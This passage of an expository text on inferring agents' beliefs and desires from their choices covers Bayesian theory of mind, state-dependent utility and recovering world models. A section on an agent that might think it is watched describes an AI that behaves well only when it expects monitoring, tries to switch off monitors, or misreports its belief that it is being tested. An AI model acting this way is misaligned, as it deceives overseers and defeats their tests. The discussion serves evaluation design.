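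The full system answered 81.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 76.7 for the best earlier method and 93.0 for people. Without the small model's correction, the largest language model scored 69.4 per cent. Accuracy stayed close to 80 per cent in five settings the small model had not seen, including ancient Egypt and outer space. The training helped more with goals than with beliefs. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 51 to 69 per cent on goals but only from 84 to 85 on beliefs.

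LaBToM used a small language model only to translate sentences that people wrote, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty", into logical formulas. The program scored the player's moves with a planner, used Bayes' rule to find the probability of each belief, and calculated how probable each formula was. The translations were acceptable 91 per cent of the time. Across 20 mazes, LaBToM's correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o was given sample ratings.

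| System | Source of the hypotheses | Source of the action probabilities | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoToM* | Language model | Language model | Correct answers to set questions |
| LAIP (Gelpí and colleagues) | Language model | Language model | A Bayesian observer, set questions, and one character's known preferences |
| The 2025 planner with a small corrective model | The question's answer options | Large language model, corrected by a small one | Correct answers to set questions |
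| LaBToM (Ying and colleagues) | A complete list for each maze | Planner with a softmax choice rule | People's ratings |

These comparisons are good evidence that splitting up the inference helped the language models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do much better on their own, so splitting it up may no longer be necessary.

### The circularity worry

A language model trained on human writing learns a lot about how people with certain beliefs and desires behave. When it helps to interpret another AI system, it may therefore propose humanlike beliefs and desires even if the system is nothing like a person. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose biased or stereotypical hypotheses, which the method could then entrench. Their main concern is unfair conclusions about people, but stereotypes about what an assistant or a machine wants could affect an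 interpretation in the same way.

The problem is especially awkward for radical interpretation, where the interpreter is supposed to start from non-mental facts about the agent. An estimate of how likely an agent is to open a cabinet if it wants wine already relies on a theory of how wanting leads to action. BToM and human interpreters who follow Lewis's version of charity also use such a theory. But BToM's theory consists of a few equations, so a critic can change β and see what happens, while a language model's theory is spread across billions of parameters, where no one can find the corresponding number.

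Shared training can also make a bad interpretation look good. Suppose two language models have learned from human writing that people who are ill eat soup. If one plays Alice when she is ill and the other interprets her behavior, the second will correctly predict that she chooses soup, whether or not the first has anything like a preference. Asking several language models to check the interpretation would not help much if they all learned the same association.

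One can answer this worry by separating proposing a hypothesis from testing it. An idea about an AI system can come from human writing as long as it leads to predictions that could turn out false. For example, a language model can suggest that the agent wants M, and an interpreter can then check whether the agent goes to look for M less often after evidence that M is unlikely to be there. Human writing is also a sensible source of hypotheses when the system learned mostly from human writing, although later training may have changed the system a great deal.

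This answer works only if the test does not depend on the same expectations, and existing systems suggest two ways to ensure that. One is to use the language model only for translation, as Ying and colleagues do, and leave the scoring to a planner whose assumptions are written down. The other is to keep a language model as the scorer but train the small corrective model on AI agents with assigned goals, instead of on simulated people in apartments. If AI agents tend to be short-sighted in a way that people are not, the corrective model could learn this from their recorded behaviour. The corrected scorer would be a better basis for interpreting an AI system than an uncorrected language model or a planner designed to match people, so long as the agents actually pursued their assigned goals.

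Neither arrangement fully removes the human starting point. If every hypothesis predicts badly, the interpreter learns that the list is inadequate but not what is missing, and a language model may keep suggesting variations on familiar human motives. If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, testing cannot correct the odds that the language model initially gave them. For example, if the model judges that an agent that does not want M is nine times as likely to have a low credence as a high one, that ratio will stay the same however many walks the interpreter observes.

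## Different beliefs and desires that produce the same choices

Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same observable behaviour. A credence is *identifiable* if observable behaviour and the model's assumptions together determine it uniquely. In the example of Harold's walk, an observer could not separate his credence from his desire using one choice. An observer who can set the terms of an agent's choices can separate the two much better, but still needs an assumption about utility that those choices cannot confirm.

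### One bet, three agents

Suppose an agent can accept or decline a bet. If it accepts, it gains utility B if some event happens and loses utility C if the event doesn't happen. Declining is worth 0. If p is the agent's credence in the event, the softmax choice rule gives:

P(accept) = σ(β × [pB − (1 − p)C])

Here σ is the *logistic function*, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which appeared in the softmax rule for two options. The table describes three agents who accept the bet equally often.

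| Rationality parameter β | Credence p | Gain B | Loss C | Expected utility | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 5/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

B and C are the agent's own utilities, so the observer cannot infer them from the terms of the bet alone. The second agent is more confident than the first and cares less about winning. The third is as confident as the first and also cares less about winning, but chooses more reliably. For all three, β times the expected utility is 1, so each accepts the bet with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. After a million repetitions, the observer would have a very precise estimate of the acceptance rate but still could not tell which agent was choosing.

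### Varying the payoffs

Repeating the same bet adds nothing, but changing its terms does. Suppose for now that the observer knows the utilities B and C and can vary them. Taking the log odds of acceptance, the logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of declining, turns the choice rule into a straight line:

log odds = βp × B − β(1 − p) × C

Each extra unit of gain raises the log odds by βp, and each extra unit of loss lowers them by β(1 − p). If the observer finds slopes of 0.75 and 0.25, then β is their sum, 1, and p is the first slope divided by that sum, 0.75.

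Three offers are enough to find the slopes. Suppose the agent accepts with probability 0.731 when B and C are both 2, with probability 0.924 when B rises to 4, and with probability 0.5 when B is 2 and C rises to 6. The log odds are 1, 2.5 and 0. Compared with the first offer, they rise by 1.5 for two extra units of gain and fall by 1 for four extra units of loss, which gives slopes of 0.75 and 0.25.

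The estimate is sensitive to noise. In 100 trials of the second offer, an acceptance rate of 0.90 instead of 0.924 could easily occur by chance, and it would lower the estimate of p from 0.75 to about 0.71. More trials and more offers would reduce this error. A fourth offer would also test the model, because some choice of the two slopes and a constant will always fit three offers but might not fit a fourth.

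In practice an observer controls money or points, not utilities. If each point is worth k units of utility to the agent, the slopes become βkp and βk(1 − p). The observer can no longer separate β from k, but the ratio of the slopes still gives p. The observer therefore doesn't need to know how much the agent cares about points overall to infer p.

The ratio is misleading if the agent cares more about losing a point than gaining one. If losses count twice as much as gains, slopes of 0.75 and 0.25 imply a credence of 0.86, not 0.75. The observer can detect this asymmetry by also offering the opposite bet, which pays if the event does *not* happen. The table compares three agents that respond identically to the first bet, and shows slopes without their signs.

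| How payoffs count | p | β | Bet on the event: gain slope | Bet on the event: loss slope | Bet against it: gain slope | Bet against it: loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payoffs count equally | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Losses count twice as much as gains | 0.86 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| All payoffs count three times as much if the event happens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

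The opposite bet identifies the agent in the second row, but it doesn't distinguish the first agent from the third. Their slopes are the same in every column, even though one has a credence of 0.75 and the other 0.5.

### Payoffs worth more in some circumstances

The third agent has a *state-dependent utility*, which means that how much it values a payoff depends on what else is true when it receives it. For example, someone who wins £10 if her train is cancelled may reasonably value the money three times as much in that event, because she will need a taxi. She will then bet like someone who values money the same either way but is more confident that the train will be cancelled. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, give the examples of insurance on irreplaceable things, such as life, health and heirlooms, and crimes for which a person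 may lose their freedom.

The problem goes beyond a factor of three. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the general argument. Take an agent with credence p(s) in each state s and a utility u(x) for each payoff x, and let q(s) be any other set of credences that gives every state some probability. Then:

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u(x)

Absorbing the term in square brackets into the utility makes the utility depend on the state. An agent with credences q and this new utility assigns every bet the same expected utility as before, so it makes the same choices, and under the softmax rule it makes the same mistakes at the same rate. In the betting example, a credence of 0.1 also fits the observed slopes if payoffs count 27 times as much when the event happens and β is about 0.28. Unless the observer limits how much utility can vary between states, every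 credence strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with the bets.

Always preferring the explanation with constant utility, because it is simpler, may not settle which explanation is right. Baccelli illustrates this with an example adapted from the statisticians Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose there are two currencies, and a unit of the second is worth one unit of the first if an event happens and two if it doesn't. An agent is indifferent between winning one unit of the first currency if the event happens and winning one unit of it if the event doesn't happen. An observer who pays in the first currency, and assumes that its utility is constant, infers a credence of 0.5. The same agent is also indifferent between winning two units of the second currency if the event happens and winning one unit of it if the event doesn't happen. An observer who pays in the second currency, and assumes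 that its utility is constant, therefore infers a credence of one third. The two explanations are equally simple and differ only in which currency the observer assumed to have constant utility.

An interpreter of an AI system faces this choice whenever rewards come in more than one form. The relative values of points, computing time and the operator's approval may change with circumstances, so a credence inferred from bets in one may differ from a credence inferred from bets in another.

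### What Ramsey and Savage assumed

Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, who founded the practice of measuring credences by choices, both relied on assumptions that keep state-dependent utility out. Ramsey began with an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth or falsity the agent doesn't care about in itself. Suppose the agent prefers x to y but is indifferent between getting x if the proposition is true and y otherwise, and getting y if it is true and x otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the derivation:

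p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y) = p × u(y) + (1 − p) × u(x)

Since u(x) and u(y) differ, p must be 0.5. Ramsey could then use this value to measure utilities, and then other credences. But the derivation assumes that x is worth the same whether the proposition is true or false. If payoffs count three times as much when it is true, the same indifference implies a credence of 0.25.

Some of Ramsey's followers define an ethically neutral event by this pattern of indifference, so that an observer can check for it. Baccelli objects that the pattern yields a credence of 0.5 only if one has already excluded state-dependent utility, which is the point at issue. Ramsey's own definition instead concerns whether the agent cares about the event, so an observer needs to know something about the agent's desires before measuring its beliefs, and a radical interpreter does not start with that knowledge.

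Savage replaced the neutral proposition with axioms about preferences. One of them, P3, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls State Neutrality, requires that learning which state is actual should not change how the agent ranks outcomes. Another, P4, requires that the size of a prize should not affect which of two events the agent would rather stake it on. These axioms exclude a person who prefers lemonade to cocoa on hot days and the reverse on cold ones, but not the traveller with the unreliable train, who prefers £10 to £5 whether or not it runs and would bet on the same events for either sum. Her preferences have the same order in both states and differ only in strength, so they satisfy both axioms. Savage's theorem gives a unique credence only if we also assume that their strength is constant, and no pattern in her bets can confirm that assumption.

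A natural fix is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "£10 when the train is cancelled" and "£10 when it runs" count as separate prizes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. The traveller would therefore need a preference about an impossible option that gives her "£10 when the train is cancelled" in the state where it runs.

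### Getting more from the agent than bets

Economists have looked for ways around the problem since at least 1961, when Jacques Drèze studied agents who can influence the event they are betting on. Suppose an agent will receive a payoff of 10 whether or not the event happens, and can press a button that makes the event slightly more likely. If the payoff is worth the same to the agent in both cases, pressing gains it nothing. If the payoff is worth three times as much when the event happens, pressing raises the agent's expected utility by 20 times the change in probability. The agent may also want the event for its own sake, so the observer can compare how keen it is to press when the payoff is 10 and when it is 0. A difference would show that the payoff's value to the agent depends on whether the event happens.

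This reveals how the value of payoffs varies, and the observer can then use the bets to work out the credence. The method depends on the agent believing that the button works and that pressing it has no downside, or at least the same downside in each case. Baccelli proves a version for any number of states, which requires that the agent's influence can produce as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. He also has to assume that a payoff's utility doesn't depend on which option the agent chose, because otherwise the original problem returns separately for each option.

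Baccelli argues against the common view that influence of this kind is the only remedy. An agent that does not maximise expected utility may reveal its beliefs without it. For example, a very cautious agent might have several probabilities for an event and judge each bet by whichever makes it look worst. It then uses different probabilities for different bets, and a single rescaling of utility may not reproduce the effect of them all. This does little to help inverse planning, since BToM and most models like it assume expected utility, and under that assumption bets alone do not determine the credence. A set of probabilities inferred from a cautious agent's choices may also partly reflect its caution, which is closer to a desire than to a belief.

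Karni and Schmeidler instead ask the agent to compare options under stipulated probabilities. They describe a football fan deciding whether to watch a match in the stadium or on television, who can say before hearing the forecast what he would do given a 15 per cent chance of rain. They also ask him for stranger comparisons, such as whether he would rather be in the stadium in the rain or at home on a sunny day. In the traveller's case, her choices under stipulated probabilities show that money is worth three times as much to her if the train is cancelled as if it runs. Her real bets show that three times her credence in a cancellation equals three times her credence that the train will run, so both credences are 0.5.

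The answer is unique only if the agent prefers some outcomes to others in every state. A person who is indifferent between all prizes in some state makes the same choices as if she thought that state impossible. Similarly, the choices of the agent that doesn't want Mexican food don't reveal whether it expects to find truck M. The two sets of preferences must also be consistent with each other, which is a strong requirement when one set is hypothetical. A researcher can easily tell a language model to assume certain probabilities, but must check that it uses them instead of its own.

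A method that infers a unique credence from choices may still infer the wrong one. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two systems for state-dependent preferences. The first relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and doesn't guarantee a unique credence. The second guarantees a unique credence, but it may differ from the one given by Anscombe and Aumann's classic theorem, even when preferences look independent of the state.

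### Why economists began to ask

The agents in these examples have unusual utilities, but expectations and preferences can also be hard to separate when the utilities are ordinary, as the economist Charles Manski (2004) shows in *Measuring Expectations*. His example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers value fairness.

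Manski considers six types of proposer. Each either wants only its own payoff or cares about fairness, in the sense that its utility is its own payoff multiplied by the responder's. Each also has one of three expectations about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $12 to divide, the offers that maximise expected utility are:

| What the proposer wants | Chance rises from ½ at $0 to 1 at $6 | Chance rises from 0 at $0 to 1 at $6 | Chance rises from 0 at $0 to 1 at $12 |
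|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| A fair outcome | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four care only about their own payoff. These two offer half because they think a lower offer is too likely to be rejected.

Economists have usually dealt with this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only preferences to infer. Manski finds this implausible because people estimating the odds are as short of data as the economists studying them. The assumption can also lead to wrong conclusions. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what further education will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, an interpreter who assumes that an AI system knows the facts will explain its mistakes by attributing desires it doesn't have.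 The system's model of how the world works may also be wrong, which makes the inference even harder.

Manski recommends asking people for their subjective probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. In the $12 game, one could ask a proposer who has offered $6 how likely the responder would have been to accept $3. The three expectations imply answers of 0.75, 0.33 and 0.25. An answer of 0.75 means that the proposer wants fairness, and 0.25 means that it is selfish. An answer of 0.33 leaves both possible, because fair and selfish proposers with that expectation both offer $6. A second game in which the responder has to accept any offer would tell them apart, because a selfish proposer would keep everything.

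Stated probabilities help most when the observer combines them with well-chosen situations. But Manski mostly takes it for granted that survey answers reflect what people believe. That is reasonable for a survey about job security, where respondents have little to gain by lying, but it is a much larger assumption for an AI system whose answers affect how its developers train or restrict it. An observer may also learn something without asking questions, using weaker assumptions. Castillo, Cross and Freer show that in a family of simple bargaining games, a minimal set of restrictions on beliefs and preferences is enough to test whether behaviour fits a well-behaved preference ordering.

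### Utilities spread along a path

When an agent acts in several steps, its choices also leave open how its utility is distributed among them. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the state in which the task is over, and let γ be the discount factor. Replace the utility U of each step from state s to state s′ with:

U′(s, a, s′) = U(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this change *potential shaping*. Along any complete path, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. The total reward of every path from a given starting state s therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the agent ranks its options as before.

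Suppose an interpreter adds 5 to the hungry student's utility when he reaches the corner of the building and subtracts 5 when he leaves it. The student's behaviour stays the same, so the interpreter cannot infer from his walk to lunch that he enjoys reaching the corner. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues work out which such ambiguities remain for different kinds of data, even when the data are unlimited. This kind of change to the utilities, called potential shaping, is fairly harmless if the interpreter compares only complete paths, but misleading if the interpreter treats the utility of a single step as something the agent wants.

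### An agent that may think someone is watching

For AI safety, the ambiguity matters most when an agent behaves well. Suppose an agent could do something its developers have forbidden, such as copying a confidential file. It gains 10 from the act if nobody is monitoring it and loses 10 if somebody is, and refraining is worth 0. If m is its credence that somebody is monitoring it, the expected utility of the act is:

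10 × (1 − m) − 10 × m = 10 − 20m

An agent that always takes the better option therefore refrains whenever m is above 0.5. In those cases, it makes the same choice as an agent that doesn't want to do the act at all.

With softmax noise, the two agents can even choose the lower-valued action equally often. For example, the second agent might value the act at −8 whether or not anybody is watching, with β = 0.5 for both agents.

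| Agent | Credence that it is monitored | Expected utility of the act | Probability of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to do it but not to be caught | 0.9 | −8 | 0.018 |
| Does not want to do it | 0.9 | −8 | 0.018 |
| Wants to do it but not to be caught | 0.1 | +8 | 0.982 |
| Does not want to do it | 0.1 | −8 | 0.018 |

Suppose an interpreter starts with a probability of 0.1 that the agent wants to do the forbidden act. The agent then refrains in a thousand tests, each time with credence 0.9 that it is being tested. The probability remains 0.1, because the agent would refrain in these tests whether or not it wanted to do the act. The record is still evidence that the agent will behave well when it thinks it is probably being watched.

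The threshold of 0.5 depends on the stakes. If the penalty for being caught is 90 instead of 10, the agent refrains whenever m is above 0.1, so a test that leaves it only slightly suspicious will still fail to separate the two. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) reach a related conclusion from a different source of ambiguity. They prove that what an AI system does in one environment only partly determines what it will do in another.

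The example matters because there is evidence that some AI systems can tell tests from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading language models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people did. According to METR's 2026 account of the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents had beliefs about how their test's scorer worked. If that account is correct, the agents believed they were in a test. Neither finding shows that a model refrained from something it wanted to do because it expected to be caught, but they make it unsafe to assume that m is low just because nobody has told the system it is being tested.

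### Observations that would separate the two agents

The most direct test is to give the agent a chance to do the forbidden act when it has good reason to think nobody is watching. If m is 0.1 and the agent refrains, the probability that it wants to do the act falls from 0.5 to 0.018. But it is hard to know that m is 0.1. Testers cannot let the agent do something really dangerous, so they simulate the consequences or choose a harmless act, and either may show the agent that it is being tested.

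Suppose the interpreter thinks there is an even chance that a particular test is convincing, with m equal to 0.1 if it is and 0.9 if it isn't. One refusal then lowers the probability that the agent wants to do the act from 0.5 to 0.34. If an agent that sees through the test once sees through it every time, further refusals in the same test can never lower that probability below one third. Refusals in five tests with different designs, each with its own even chance of being convincing, would lower it to about 0.03. The interpreter therefore learns much more from running a variety of tests than from running one test many times, provided the designs don't share a flaw that lets the agent see through them all.

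The interpreter can also change only the agent's evidence about monitoring and compare its behaviour. An agent that wants to do the act should do it more often as signs of monitoring disappear, while one that doesn't should refrain at about the same rate. But a notice that logging is off might also suggest that the rules are relaxed, and an agent that wants only to follow the rules might then change its behaviour too. Adding a reminder that the act is still forbidden would help to separate these explanations.

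The interpreter could also let the agent find out whether anybody is watching. At m = 0.5, learning the answer is worth 5 to the agent that wants to do the act, because half the time it could then go ahead safely. Under the same softmax rule, that agent would look with probability 0.92 if looking carried no penalty, compared with 0.5 for an agent to which the answer makes no difference. At m = 0.9, learning the answer is worth only 1 and the probability drops to 0.62, so this test works best on an agent that is really unsure whether it is being watched. An agent might also look out of curiosity or because it was told to document its surroundings, so the interpreter would need to see whether what it learns changes what it does next.

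Drèze's idea of letting the agent influence the event applies here too. Switching off the monitor is worth 10 to the agent that wants to act unseen and nothing to the other agent, so trying to switch it off would be strong evidence of bad intentions. Not trying is only weak evidence of good intentions, because if the attempt might itself be monitored, a careful agent that wants to act unseen will hold back for the same reason as before.

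As Manski would suggest, the interpreter could ask the agent how likely it thinks it is that it is being tested, and use the answer to decide how much weight to give a refusal. A refusal should barely change the posterior if the agent honestly answers 0.9, but should change it a great deal if the agent honestly answers 0.1. An agent that wants to do the forbidden act has a reason to say 0.1 when it believes 0.9, because its refusal then looks more reassuring. Its answers are more useful if the interpreter can check them against behavior it has less reason to manipulate, such as how well it sorts other agents' transcripts into tests and ordinary use.

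Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that believes a file is fake may copy it because it thinks nothing is at stake, even though it wouldn't copy a real one. An interpreter who assumes the agent thought the file was real will attribute to it a desire it doesn't have.

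## Recovering an agent's model of the world

An agent can be wrong about what its own actions do, as well as about single facts, such as whether a file is real or fake. A coding agent that deletes a file may believe that the delete command moves files to a recycle bin, in which case the deletion doesn't show that it wanted the file gone. Researchers call the rules by which actions change an environment its *dynamics*. An agent's *world model* is its own representation of how the environment works, including these rules. BToM can't represent an agent's mistaken beliefs about dynamics.

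These mistakes are easy to confuse with unusual desires. Suppose a player has two buttons, left and right, and presses left in every round of a game. The player may want the target on the left and believe the buttons work as labelled, or want the target on the right and believe the buttons are swapped. Both hypotheses predict the same presses, so observing more rounds would not distinguish them.

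A player that presses left may want the left-hand target, or it may want the right-hand target and believe the buttons are swapped. Knowing the player's goal in some rounds helps the observer tell which. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.05 that the player believes the buttons are swapped, and that 90 per cent of the time the player presses the button it thinks is correct. In three rounds the observer asks the player to reach the right-hand target, and each time it presses left. The probability that it believes the buttons are swapped rises to 0.97. In a fourth round the player picks its own target, and the observer considers both targets equally likely before seeing it press left again. The observer should now give a probability of 0.88 that the player wants the right-hand target. An observer who assumed that the player understood the buttons would give 0.10.

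### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, tried to infer everything at once. From recordings of an agent's steps, they set out to estimate its rewards, the dynamics it believes in, and the real dynamics. The probability of a recorded path has two factors for each step:

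P(path) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ [π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action. The first factor, π(aₜ | sₜ), is the probability of the agent's choice, which depends on its rewards and on what it believes its actions do. The second is the probability of the next state, which depends only on the real dynamics.

The choice follows a softmax rule, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The believed dynamics, P_A, enter through the value of each action:

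Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P_A(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. V(s) is close to the value of the best action when one action stands out, and higher than that value when several are about equally good. The program starts with a guess at the rewards and dynamics, computes the values and choice probabilities, and adjusts the guess in the direction that makes the recorded paths more probable. It repeats the computation and adjustment until the estimates settle.

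This approach can support conclusions about places the agent never went. For example, an agent that takes the long way round a forest probably expects trouble inside it. Herman and colleagues simulated such an agent on a map made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest. Their method predicted the agent's behaviour better than two existing methods and needed far fewer recordings. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately than an estimate based only on the observed moves, and kept its advantage when they applied the results to a second map.

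In this experiment, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent's beliefs about the dynamics were correct, so avoiding the forest was evidence about the forest itself. The experiment did not test whether the method can detect a mistaken belief. Without the assumption, the agent might avoid the forest because it wrongly thinks the ground is difficult, or because it dislikes dark parts of the map.

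### Learning beliefs from known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separated the two unknowns by learning the beliefs first. Programs usually learn dynamics by comparing each action with what happened next. This doesn't work for believed dynamics, because a mistaken user expected something else to happen. Their method instead asks which dynamics would make the user's actions sensible:

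1. Record the user attempting several tasks with known rewards.
2. Guess the dynamics T that the user believes in, which are the same for every task, and the action values Qᵢ for each task i.
3. Adjust T and the action values until the recorded actions are as probable as possible and the values agree with what T and the known rewards imply.
4. In a new task with unknown rewards, infer the rewards in the usual way, but with T in place of the real dynamics.

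The third step minimises this quantity:

−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

The first sum covers the recorded actions and is small when the softmax rule makes them probable. The second sum penalises action values that don't follow from T and the rewards, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the program could fit the actions by adjusting Qᵢ alone, and the actions would provide no information about T.

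Even when the rewards are known, one task is not enough to identify the user's beliefs, because the program could explain every choice by supposing that the user expected that action to lead straight to the target. A second task with a different target makes this harder, since the user cannot believe that pressing the same button in the same place leads straight to both targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior that limits T to outcomes that some available action can really produce. Under this prior, a user may think that "left" moves down, for instance, but not that it jumps across the map.

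The method makes two further assumptions that are harder to check. It assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same throughout, so it doesn't suit someone who is quickly learning the controls. It also assumes that the user plans nearly optimally given those beliefs. Suppose an agent is told to find truck M but eats at K every day because it looks only one step ahead. The method may conclude that the agent thinks the path round the building doesn't lead to M. Knowing the goal helps distinguish the agent's beliefs from its rewards here, but the method can still mistake bad planning for a false belief.

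### Tests with simulated and human users

In simulations, Reddy and colleagues could compare the recovered beliefs with the ones they had given the user. One simulated user moved around a grid of 49 squares with mistaken beliefs about what its four buttons did. The method recovered these beliefs more accurately when it had more tasks to learn from, and when the user mixed up the buttons in the same way on every square. The prior helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from square to square.

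Another simulated user steered a point towards a target. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user behaved as if they controlled velocity and the point had no inertia. The point therefore overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. The method correctly inferred both mistakes from 49 tasks.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether learning a user's beliefs helped to infer its rewards. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user with the mixed-up buttons understood them, failed to recover the user's rewards. The same algorithm succeeded when it used the believed dynamics already learned from other tasks. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated the rewards and believed dynamics together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the dynamics first. This is good evidence for using known goals to learn beliefs, at least when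 the user's other habits match the model. Reddy and colleagues add that their method can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

They then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as separate tasks. The program compared only 100 possible beliefs about the game, each a random setting of seven physical parameters such as engine power and game speed. It found that game speed made the most difference. The players' actions made more sense for a slower game than for the one they were playing. To assist them, the program worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game.

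Players with this help landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is weaker evidence that the program had found the players' beliefs. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might make the game easier for anyone, including a player who understood it perfectly but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler model because the full one is too demanding. Either kind of player would look like someone who believed the game was slower. Pausing the game and asking players to predict where the craft will go could separate these explanations, since reaction time would no longer matter.

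To apply this approach to an AI system, researchers could give a coding agent many tasks in which it needs to keep or remove files, infer what it thinks each command does, and then use this to interpret a deletion that nobody asked for. But Reddy and colleagues used models of continuous environments with at most seven parameters, and they say larger models would need better ways of ruling out false solutions. Representing a language model's beliefs about its tools would take far more parameters.

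### Finding the point of indifference

An observer can learn still more by changing the environment as well as the goal. Imagine an agent that earns one point for correctly guessing whether a lamp is lit. The observer wants to know r, the agent's credence that the lamp will light if somebody forces its switch on. The observer announces that somebody will remove the bulb with probability q, and will otherwise force the switch on. The agent's credence that the lamp will be lit is then (1 − q) × r, so it should guess "lit" if this exceeds one half.

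The observer now raises q until the agent changes its guess. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then 0.625 × r = 0.5, so r is 0.8. Under the softmax rule, the switching point is the same for any positive β, so the observer does not need to know how reliably the agent chooses.

Next, the observer repeats the procedure with the switch forced off. If the agent's credence in a lit lamp is now 0.1, it treats the switch as a cause of the light. If the credence is still 0.8, it doesn't, even if it has learned that the switch and the lamp usually go together. It may believe, for example, that a sensor turns the switch on when the lamp lights up. (For credences below one half, the observer can mix in a case where the lamp is certain to be lit.)

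The calculation depends on knowing the agent's utility. If a correct guess of "lit" is worth three times as much to the agent as a correct guess of "unlit", it will switch when its credence that the lamp is lit is 0.25. The same switch at q = 0.375 then implies that r is 0.4. The problem of payoffs that are worth more in some circumstances therefore also affects inferences about the agent's causal beliefs.

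Richens and Everitt (2024) generalise this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that if an agent chooses the best action after every change in a large enough family of changes to its environment, its choices determine a causal model of the variables that affect its utility. If its choices are only close to the best, an observer can recover an approximate model. The proof assumes that the agent's action does not alter the variables on which its utility depends, as when somebody guesses the weather. It also assumes that different environments call for different actions, because an agent whose best action never changed would never reach a point of indifference.

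As Bellot and colleagues summarise the result, the more environments an agent can handle, the closer its success comes to being equivalent to acting on a causal model. Such an agent must encode the model in the sense that somebody could reconstruct it from the agent's choices, but the theorem does not show that the agent stores the model in a separate part of itself. The recovered model is roughly true because the agent in the theorem performs well. An agent with a false model would reveal that model in the same way, if it understood the announced changes and chose well given what it believed.

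### Two models with the same training behaviour

Developers often need to predict how a system will behave in one environment from how it behaved in another. Bellot and colleagues ask to what extent this is possible. They represent the agent's world model as a *structural causal model*, in which a function determines each variable from the variables that influence it and from hidden factors. An *intervention* replaces one of these functions with a fixed value, as when a drug holds a patient's blood pressure at a certain level. They assume the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its model.

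They then assume that the agent is *grounded* in its training environment, which means that for every decision d:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

V is the set of observed variables, including the utility Y. P_d gives their real probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d gives the agent's beliefs about them. A grounded agent is right about the effects of every decision it could make in training. This very charitable assumption helps the observer a great deal, because the agent's beliefs about training can then be learned from the data. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the agent's utility and has unlimited data.

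In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which I will call A and B. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is at one level and 0 if it is at another. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The table shows the outcomes of A and B for each type in training, then the outcomes that two possible world models predict when a second drug fixes Z at 1.

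| Hidden type | Z in training | Training: A, B | Z fixed at 1, first model: A, B | Z fixed at 1, second model: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
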